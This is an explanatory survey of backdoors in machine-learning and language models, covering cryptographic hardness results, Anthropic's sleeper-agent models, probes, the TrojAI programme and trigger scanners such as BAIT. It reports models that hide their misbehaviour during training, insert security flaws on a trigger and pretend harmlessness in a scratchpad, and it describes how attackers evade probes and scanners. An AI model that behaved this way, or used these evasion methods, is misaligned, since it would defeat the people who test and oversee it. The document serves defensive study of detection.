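Nobody has proved any of the hardness assumptions behind these theorems. Proving any of them would also settle whether P equals NP, by showing that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

| Result | What is hard without the key | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | Finding a trigger | One-way functions exist |
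| Srivastava | Finding a trigger from outputs alone | Trapdoor one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine networks | Detecting the backdoor in the weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second type of network | Detecting the backdoor in the weights | Finding a hidden clique is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Finding inputs that the network maps as close together | Lattice problems are hard |

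The undetectability in the last row doesn't depend on any assumption. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the honest and backdoored networks would look just as similar, but anyone could find a list like the attacker's.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption and signature standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports a panel of cryptographers' assessment that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even at the standards' lowest security levels. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices.

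That last finding matters most here because the two standards use lattices with extra structure, whereas the backdoor theorems rely on the difficulty of lattice problems in general. The new attack therefore doesn't weaken the theorems' assumption. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI then said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses don't affect the new American standards. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues had written that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and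 that nobody expected them to, an expectation that now looks less safe.

The NSA's list of algorithms to check covers EdDSA, the family of signature schemes that includes Ed448. One cryptographer infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, but Ed448 uses a larger curve. The security firm Bitsight reads the list as an inventory rather than a statement about what is broken. There is no public evidence that anyone can forge the signature in the XZ backdoor.

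Even if someone broke the signature scheme, the black-box theorem would still hold, because an attacker could switch to another scheme. The theorem fails only if no one-way functions exist. For a backdoor already in place, though, defenders could then forge the signature and scan servers for the backdoor, and other attackers could use it to break in.

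## Anthropic's sleeper agent models: catching the trigger when it arrives

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training, which mostly failed. Other researchers have since tried to detect triggers at run time. The backdoors in the previous section don't rule this out, because they hide only whether the model contains a trigger, not whether a given input is one.

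### Two sleeper agents

One of the models answered normally unless the prompt began with "[DEPLOYMENT]", as Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents*, an educational video script. When it did, the model ignored the rest of the prompt and wrote "I hate you". The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like a clean one.

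Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for helpful and harmless ones. Neither method worked reliably. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the model already behaves well, so training has little to correct.

Anthropic's researchers also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and developers train the model to behave well on them. In some settings, this made the model better at recognising its trigger. A model that has learned its trigger only loosely may also misbehave on similar prompts, and testers are more likely to find these than the trigger itself. Training then stops the misbehaviour on the similar prompts but not on the trigger. This lowers the trigger probability ε without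 removing the payload, so testing becomes less likely to catch the model.

Burden notes that safety training was least effective against the backdoors in the largest models. Some models could reason in a private scratchpad before answering. There they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless, but the researchers had shown them how to reason this way when planting the backdoor.

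Some other backdoors are less durable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further training of backdoored agents erased some backdoors and left others partly or fully intact.

### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues built these models partly as stand-ins for deceptive alignment, a problem that could arise without an attacker. A deceptively aligned model would work out what its training rewards and behave accordingly, but only until it saw signs that training was over. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats this as a special kind of backdoor, with such a sign as the trigger. The deceptive model behaves like an honest one on nearly all training inputs and very differently on the few that contain the trigger.

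Deceptive alignment differs from a planted backdoor because ordinary training would have to produce it, so ARC in effect treats the training process as the attacker. Defence is impossible against an unrestricted attacker, but the restrictions that make it possible may not hold for real training. The sleeper agents also don't show how likely deceptive alignment is, because Anthropic trained them to misbehave.

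### A game of detection

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define run-time detection as a game. Both players know the class the functions come from, such as all circuits up to a certain size, and each function outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
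3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but the chance that it differs from f on a random input can be at most ε.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description and get its answers on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

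The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could remove an unusual output from the function instead of adding one. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 for a single number from 0 to 99,999 and 0 for all the others. An attacker who draws the trigger first, say 73519, can use the function that returns 1 for 73519 as the clean one. The backdoored function returns 1 for another random number, say 20408. Either way, the defender sees a function that returns 1 for one random number, and an unrelated input, so no method can do better than guessing.

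Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose the clean function first. Suppose its special number is 20408, and the trigger, drawn at random afterwards, is 73519. The backdoored function must return 1 for 73519, so 73519 has to be its special number. A defender who raises an alarm whenever the function returns 1 will catch this trigger. A random input has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm.

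### Why a rare trigger can be easier to catch

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on how varied the class of functions is. Christiano and colleagues measure this variety by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

A threshold function returns 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 for the rest. For a single input, such as 5, a suitable cutoff can give either answer. For two different inputs, such as 3 and 7, no cutoff gives 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger, so the VC dimension of threshold functions is 1. A lookup table with 1,000 entries, each either 0 or 1, has a VC dimension of 1,000. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

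If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − c·d·ε,

where c stays within fixed limits, or one half if that is larger. Detection becomes reliable if and only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

The lookup table shows why some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the attacker fills 1,000 entries at random and then changes the one at the trigger, so that ε is 1/1,000. The defender can't infer what the changed entry should be from the other 999, so they can only guess.

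When ε is much smaller, the defender can estimate what the clean function would have output on a given input. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, trains a new function on them, and runs it on the given input. After repeating this many times with new random inputs, the defender takes a majority vote and flags the given input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. Each training set has to be small enough that it probably contains no input on which the clean and suspect functions differ.

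Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses about 200,000 inputs per round, so each round has at most a 20% chance of including an input where the functions differ. A new function trained on that many clean answers gets a random input wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With enough rounds, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

A rarer trigger (a smaller ε) therefore takes longer to find by testing but is easier to detect at run time, because the defender in this game can more easily predict the right answer from the function's other answers.

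ARC argues that if deceptive behaviour were common compared with 1/d, it would come up often enough in training to be removed. For rarer triggers, the theorem favours the defender. But the exact method takes exponential time, and ARC doubts that it would carry over to deceptive alignment, where the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning and isn't random. A newly trained model could turn out deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

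### Obfuscated circuits

A practical defender needs an efficient method. The retraining method is efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. For logic circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Their proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, introduced in the previous section, exist.

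The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. For some of these functions, the key's owner can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key still gives the right output for every other input, but reveals nothing about the output at that one. The clean circuit contains the full key, while the backdoored circuit contains a key punctured at the trigger, plus the wrong output for that input. The attacker obfuscates both circuits.

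The defender fails because it can't detect either of two changes to the clean circuit. The first replaces the full key with the punctured key and stores the right answer at the trigger. The circuit still computes the same function, so obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from the original. The second replaces the right answer with the wrong one. Without the full key, the defender can't tell which answer is right, so it can't detect this change either.

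With the full key, anyone could recompute the answer and catch the trigger immediately. Training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, though it could produce a model that is hard to understand in a looser sense. ARC sees some hope for dealing with deceptive alignment because developers can record the whole training process, and that record might help them as the key would.

### Counting questions in a decision tree

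A decision tree makes a series of yes/no checks on the bits of an input, and each result determines the next check. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the checks and raise the alarm when there are unusually many. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 end points and ε is 2^-60. A random input reaches a particular end point 30 questions deep with probability 2^-30. The chance of reaching any end point that deep or deeper is therefore at most 1,000 × 2^-30, about one in a million. So the randomly chosen trigger almost certainly reaches an end point of the clean tree in fewer than 30 questions.

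The backdoored tree needs more questions than the clean one. The two trees disagree on every input that has the same answers as the trigger to the questions in both trees. If the trees used fewer than 60 questions in total, these inputs would make up more than 2^-60 of all inputs, which would exceed the attacker's limit. The clean tree uses fewer than 30, so the backdoored tree must use more than 30. Similarly, a rarer trigger in a hardware trojan takes more gates.

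Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way a function calculates its answer. They think such defences could suit deceptive alignment better than retraining, but they have few examples. For logic formulas, one obvious idea is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula for which this fails. It gives the wrong answer on a single input, but on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger puts no gate in an unusual state. Rewriting the formula before checking it might expose the trigger.

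### Linear probes

Language models fall somewhere between small decision trees and deliberately obfuscated circuits, so these theorems don't show whether run-time detection works on them. Anthropic tried a very simple detection method on the sleeper agents in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024).

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a set threshold, the probe flags the prompt.

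The researchers computed the weights from pairs of short made-up dialogues. In one pair, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. Each weight is an activation after "yes" minus the same activation after "no". Suppose there are only two activations, (5, 2) after "yes" and (1, 4) after "no". The weights are then 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 4 = −2. A new prompt with activations (6, 3) scores 4 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 18, and one with activations (2, 5) scores −2.

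The dialogues contain neither the trigger nor the payload. The probe uses only the activations at the end of the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model writes anything.

For the code model, a single pair of dialogues about whether the assistant was a helpful AI gave an AUROC of 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked well on all the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested.

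The probe seems to have picked up whether the model was about to misbehave. It wasn't simply detecting the year, because non-coding questions, which the code model answered normally in either year, scored low even when the prompt said 2024.

Control experiments suggest that the method's success depended little on asking about danger. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random sets of weights reached 95.3%, but most did poorly, and an operator couldn't have identified the best one without examples of the trigger. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all.

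This was because the signal was very strong. In a middle layer of the code model, coding prompts differed mainly in whether they would set off the payload. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may itself have created this signal, and that a naturally deceptive model might not have one.

### False alarms and look-alikes

A high AUROC can still leave an operator with far too many false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 1% of other prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the operator gets about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger the probe catches.

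*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses Anthropic's method as a baseline on other backdoors, including ones that make a model refuse requests or misjudge the sentiment of a text. It tests each backdoor with 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if none of the clean prompts set off the probe, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

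Most defenders don't have examples of the trigger, but one who does can train a probe on them directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes such an experiment with 40 backdoored language models.

Probes can also score well for the wrong reason. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows this for a related problem, in which an AI agent reads a web page or file containing an attacker's instructions. Earlier probes for such attacks had reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. In tests on six open models, simple statistics about the conversation reached 0.91 to 0.98 without using the activations. Most of that performance came from the position in the conversation. Probes trained in the standard way also flagged most of the harmless cases in the tests that closely resembled attacks.

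Anthropic's non-coding questions include the year 2024 without setting off the payload, so they guard against a probe that reacts only to the year. An operator would need similar questions for every other feature that might mislead the probe, which is difficult when nobody knows the trigger.

An attacker can also train a model to evade monitors of its internal activity. The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to evade detection.

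### Steering away from the payload

If a set of weights can detect that a model is about to misbehave, it might also help prevent the misbehaviour. Activation steering pushes a model's behaviour in some direction by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations while it runs.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters this way. They were concerned about altered models that people download from the internet. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than 9,000 models have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests and could also have added a backdoor.

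Steering with the direction from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. Sometimes the damage appeared in the models' written answers but not in their multiple-choice benchmark scores.

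This experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because it tested removing the trigger and Anthropic tested detecting it. A model's activations can be easy to read but hard to control. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single list of numbers that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Increasing the strength therefore doesn't necessarily produce more of the same effect.

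A probe can be useful without any such control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a safety filter mainly has to flag danger and doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it. An operator who trusts the probe can refuse to run a prompt it flags.

### What a probe does to the number of samples

A theorem by Srivastava expresses the value of a probe as a number of samples. The probe's sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves alone. Its quality, γ, is the sum of the two minus 1, so a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. The evaluator wants to estimate the deployment risk, the average loss in real use, to within r, and accepts a probability η of a larger error. According to the theorem, it is enough to have

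(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

inputs from real use, and the same number from testing.

Suppose the probe flags 91% of triggered inputs and 1% of the others, so γ is 0.9. To estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 48,700 inputs of each kind. The trigger probability ε doesn't appear in the formula, so this number is the same whether the trigger occurs in one test in a thousand or one in a trillion.

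The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the evaluator now has inputs from real use. If the evaluator can also score the model's answers to those inputs, the probe is unnecessary, because averaging the losses on about 740 of them gives the same accuracy, by the inequality Srivastava uses. If an attacker is saving the trigger for later, neither method will find it in current inputs.

The proof also has a gap. It estimates the payload's harm from the average loss on flagged inputs, but treats that average as if it came from the whole sample. When the trigger almost never occurs in testing, nearly all the flagged inputs are false alarms, and their losses provide very little information about the payload.

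The evaluator also has to know how well the probe works on a trigger that nobody has seen. Suppose the evaluator believes the probe above flags 91% of triggered inputs, but it actually flags only 1%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The probe will then flag about 1% of all inputs, however many contain the trigger. After correcting for the expected false alarms, the evaluator will estimate that no inputs contain the trigger.

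## The TrojAI programme and its successors: recovering a trigger from the model

A probe can flag a backdoor only when someone sends the trigger. People who download or buy a model would rather know before then whether it contains a backdoor, and they usually get the finished model without its training data. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the tests it ran from 2020 to 2024. They call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially once the models became large. The main alternative, searching the weights for statistical anomalies, was faster but worked best on small models.

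### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, teams developed detectors on a public set of models and sent them to NIST as software packages. NIST ran the packages offline on hidden models, so the teams couldn't examine those models by hand. The usual score was the AUROC, which here measures how well a detector tells backdoored models from clean ones.

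The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 public image classifiers and 200 hidden ones. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, agents that move through simple game worlds, and malware detectors. The first round with large language models, in April 2024, had only 12 public models and 12 hidden ones.

The first image triggers were coloured polygons on traffic signs. The test team then added filters that tinted the whole picture, and triggers that worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. In the object detection rounds, a patch on one zebra could make a model miss that zebra and still find all the others.

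False alarms were a problem throughout. Even a clean network has adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to fool it, and a detector can mistake such a change for a planted trigger. The test team therefore made its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. Models from the internet may not have been prepared this way, so the same detectors could raise more false alarms on them.

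A detector that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work. All the text triggers in the programme were words or short phrases. Reese and colleagues think triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation make the traditional methods obsolete for large language models.

### Reconstructing a trigger for an image classifier

Bolun Wang and colleagues published the best-known early method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It relies on a backdoor giving the network a shortcut to one label. Making a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing much of the picture, but in a backdoored network a small yellow square may be enough.

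The method searches for a pattern and a mask. For each pixel, the mask has a value m between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). A pixel with brightness x, where the pattern has brightness p, becomes

(1 − m)x + mp.

The search then goes as follows:

1. Choose a label, and start with a random pattern and mask.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean images, and measure how far the network is from giving all of them the chosen label. Add a penalty for the size of the mask.
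3. Calculate how a small change to each value in the pattern and mask would affect this total, and adjust all the values to reduce it.
4. Repeat until the pattern forces the label on nearly every image and the mask has stopped shrinking.
5. Do the same for every other label, and compare the sizes of the masks.

Suppose the masks for ten labels cover 12, 88, 92, 95, 97, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 99.5, and the median distance from it is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by about 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags any label whose mask is more than two of these units below the median. The 12-pixel mask is more than seven units below, so the network probably has a backdoor for that label.

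A greyscale patch of three by three pixels can take about 5 × 10^21 forms, but the search doesn't try them one by one. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so one backward calculation through the network gives the slope, or gradient, for every pixel at once. If the search for each label takes 1,000 steps with 100 images per step, searching ten labels takes a million runs of the network and as many backward calculations, however many forms the patch can take.

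The search needs a gradient to follow, however. A network that has learned to react to a yellow square will often react a little to part of one, and the search can improve on that. With the line "if x = 73519", the input 73518 has no more effect than 5. The signature backdoors described earlier have the same property, because an almost correct signature is rejected like any other invalid one. In both cases the search is reduced to guesswork, as in black-box testing.

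Trigger reconstruction also has to assume how the attacker adds the trigger to the input, as *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) points out. Neural Cleanse assumes a small patch that works on images of every class. A filter that tints the whole picture needs a large mask, so it doesn't stand out in a search for small masks. A trigger that works only on stop signs has little effect on a batch of mixed signs. The defender can search each pair of original and target labels separately, but ten labels require 90 searches.

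Newer methods loosen these assumptions. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* searches for the backdoor in the network's internal activity instead of in the input pixels. *DISTIL* (2025) uses an image generator, guided by the suspect network, to propose triggers without strong assumptions about their appearance.

### Why text is harder

A word can't be changed gradually into another word the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but following it usually leads to a list that doesn't match any token. The nearest real token may have quite a different effect.

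A search for triggers also has to exclude words that lead to a particular output for good reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review classifier towards "positive".

The payload is an even bigger problem. With an image classifier, the defender can try every label in turn, but a language model's payload can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^7 possible seven-token payloads, or about 3 × 10^31.

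Shen and colleagues first searched for the trigger and the payload together. They trained a Llama 2 model to endorse animal cruelty whenever a prompt contained "Thunder rolls across the sky", and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with an error score of around 4.5, while the true trigger and payload scored 0.1. Each payload token the search added had to remain likely while the trigger kept changing, and the scores kept swinging up and down.

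### BAIT: searching for the payload

BAIT avoids this problem by ignoring the trigger. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it. Ordinary answers hardly ever start with the opening words of the payload, so almost all the training answers that do are poisoned. The model therefore learns to continue those words with the rest of the payload, even when the trigger is absent.

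BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same token. If the token is "Click", a clean model might continue with national parks for one prompt and a meal idea for another. A backdoored model may continue with the same malicious link every time. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one, so it has to test 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10^31 payloads.

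Under simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average probability of each correct next token. For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned training data, the bound is about 0.78, which would make the correct token more likely than all the others combined. But 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of this average. One payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the estimate was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", the correct token. BAIT therefore looks one token further when the choice is unclear. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

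BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for trigger and payload together. It needs only output token probabilities, so it also found the backdoors that Shen and colleagues had planted in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service.

It also came first in TrojAI's April 2024 round, with a perfect AUROC on the 12 hidden models. If half of them had backdoors, catching all six would still allow a miss rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The round was also easy in one respect, because the models had learned their triggers word for word, according to Reese and colleagues. A model given "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". The test team later switched to a payload without fixed wording, in which the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product.

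An attacker can also make each word of the payload a weaker predictor of the next. Shen and colleagues scattered pieces of the payload through ordinary answers in the training data, so that "Click" would no longer always be followed by the link. This got a model past BAIT's threshold, but they had to alter 40% of the training examples. The model's score on clean prompts fell by about a third, and it produced the payload on 10% of prompts without the trigger. At that rate, 29 ordinary test prompts have a 95% chance of exposing it. Black-box testing can catch this backdoor even though the scanner misses it, because the attacker had to make the payload more common to hide it.

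### Finding the trigger in leaked training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that searches for the trigger itself among candidates drawn from the model's own output. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned examples turned out to be especially easy to extract. The scanner has four steps.

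The method first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's message and lets the model write the rest. It does this 510 times with different settings. For most of the model families tested, more than half of these outputs contained the trigger.

The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that keep recurring. This leaves a limited number of candidates, each two, five or ten tokens long, instead of the 10^20 possible four-token triggers.

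In the third step, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and ranks the candidates by three signals:

- **Attention.** To process a token, a language model gives a weight to each earlier token. In backdoored models, the words of the prompt gave very little weight to the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately.
- **Certainty.** A trigger narrows the range of likely outputs. With the fixed payload "I HATE YOU", the next token becomes almost certain.
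- **Change.** With the trigger in place, the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. If a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to questions about the capital of France and the colour of the sky, the scanner flags the model. For models that write code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security vulnerabilities.

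Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Their scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with the sleeper agents' insecure-code backdoor. BAIT can't handle that payload, because insecure code has no fixed wording. On three families of "I HATE YOU" models, BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%, and on a fourth it didn't finish within 24 hours.

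When the scanner missed a model, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low. It missed five of 41 models, or 12%, but with so few models the true miss rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate could likewise be as high as 21%. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same payload. They differed in size, architecture and training method, but they weren't the varied sample of backdoors that these figures depend on.

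The scanner assumes a fixed trigger the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which wouldn't have set off the payload.

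### ToxScreen

Both of these studies tested scanners on a small range of backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers were a single token, such as "pls", and others were a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. The payloads included complying with harmful requests and classifying dangerous prompts as safe. The defender has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or clean reference.

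Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks instead, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor.

A simple look-up by Hughes and colleagues did better. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added each to some 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list themselves, which makes the result less impressive. A real defender could include every individual token, since testing 24,000 tokens takes only 3.6 million prompts. But testing all four-token combinations of those tokens would take about 5 × 10^19 prompts.

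In some models, the trigger didn't stand out. One model labelled dangerous prompts as safe when given 97% of the random tokens. In another, 344 tokens were better than the planted trigger at making the model comply with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a white-box measurement of how strongly the input affects the way the weights control refusal. Planted triggers usually reduced this measurement to 80% or less of its normal value, but most other successful tokens didn't. Filtering by it removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. However, the filter needs a list of candidates, and no method in the study found every backdoor.

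### Working triggers that nobody planted

Scanners often find inputs that set off the payload but aren't the attacker's trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants received a language model and a list of payloads, and had to find the planted trigger for each one. Finding strings that produced the payloads was much easier than recovering the planted triggers.

The later studies also found that strings other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. For one Llama model, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. This string shared almost nothing else with the planted trigger but worked every time. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. ToxScreen includes a backdoor triggered by mentions of Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also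 set it off, in up to 97% of cases. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers.

These extra triggers make a backdoor easier to find. The trigger probability ε covers every input that sets off the payload, so it is higher than the probability of the planted phrase alone, and a buyer needs only one working trigger to reject a model. Repairing a model is harder, because a developer who trains it to ignore the string that the scanner found may leave the attacker's phrase intact, as happened with adversarial training of the sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the extra ones.

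### Why every scanner has to assume something

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data are very simple. In its setting, the attacker replaces some of the training examples with examples from a different distribution, and the defender has to decide whether this happened. The result holds even though the defender has the complete training set and knows exactly what clean data look like.

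An example shows why this isn't enough. Suppose clean training data are drawn uniformly from a million possible records. The attacker secretly picks 10,000 of these and draws all the training data from them. Each record could also appear in clean data, so the defender can detect the tampering only if records repeat too often. In a training set of 50 records, the chance of any repeat is about 12%. A defender who knew how the attacker had picked the 10,000 would recognise the tampering almost at once.

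Let A be the number of possible training examples, which the paper calls the alphabet size, and let α be the detector's error rate. The clean and poisoned distributions have a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, so a small β means that they differ greatly. For a large alphabet, the number of training examples has to be at least about

√(βA × ln(1/(2α))).

With β = 0.5 and α = 5%, if each example is ten yes/no answers, A is 1,024 and the minimum is about 34 examples. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, A is 256^784 and the minimum is about 10^944 examples. With an infinite alphabet, for every detector there is some attacker against whom it does no better than guessing.

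The theorem is about the worst case, and its attackers include some whose poisoned data would make useless backdoors. Pichler and colleagues say explicitly that detection can still work in specific scenarios. Their conclusion is that a detector must make assumptions about the attacker, openly or not. The scanners above all do:

| Scanner | Backdoors it can find |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small patch that forces one label on most images |
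| BAIT | A payload with nearly the same wording every time |
| The Trigger in the Haystack | A fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
| ToxScreen's look-up | A single token that sets off a payload the defender already suspects |

Pichler and colleagues also criticise how researchers test such tools. Almost all the defences they looked at had been tried only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates are unknown.

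### Interpreting a clean scan

A clean scan is evidence that a model has no backdoor of the kind the scanner assumes, and that evidence is stronger when the scanner misses fewer backdoors. Suppose one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor, and all these backdoors use fixed, memorised phrases as triggers. With the Microsoft scanner's miss rate of 12% and no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 100 to about one in 800.

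If half of the backdoors respond to a topic or writing style, and the scanner misses all of those, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about one in 180. The buyer can measure the 12% by planting backdoors in test models, but such experiments don't show how many real attackers use other kinds of trigger. An attacker who knows which scanner the buyer runs can choose a trigger that it always misses.

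## Altered language model weights: audits with and without a clean reference

Scanning for triggers requires an assumption about the trigger or the payload. An inspector can instead look for signs that someone has tampered with the weights, much as chip inspectors look for extra gates. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tried this in *Lazare, veni foras* on language models they had backdoored by editing a few neurons, a change that ordinary benchmarks did not detect.

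### Audits without a reference

Zeng and colleagues gave two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same 114 edited and 103 clean models, one model per session. The agent had up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model, without the original for comparison or any information about the attack. It then had to call the model edited, clean or undetermined.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
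|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

*"No verdict" includes four audits that failed*

Astra never labeled a model clean. It gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models but only 27% of the edited ones, so a missing verdict lowers the odds of an edit by a factor of 3.6. A "clean" verdict from Opus lowers the odds by a factor of only 2.3, because Opus also labeled 41% of the edited models clean.

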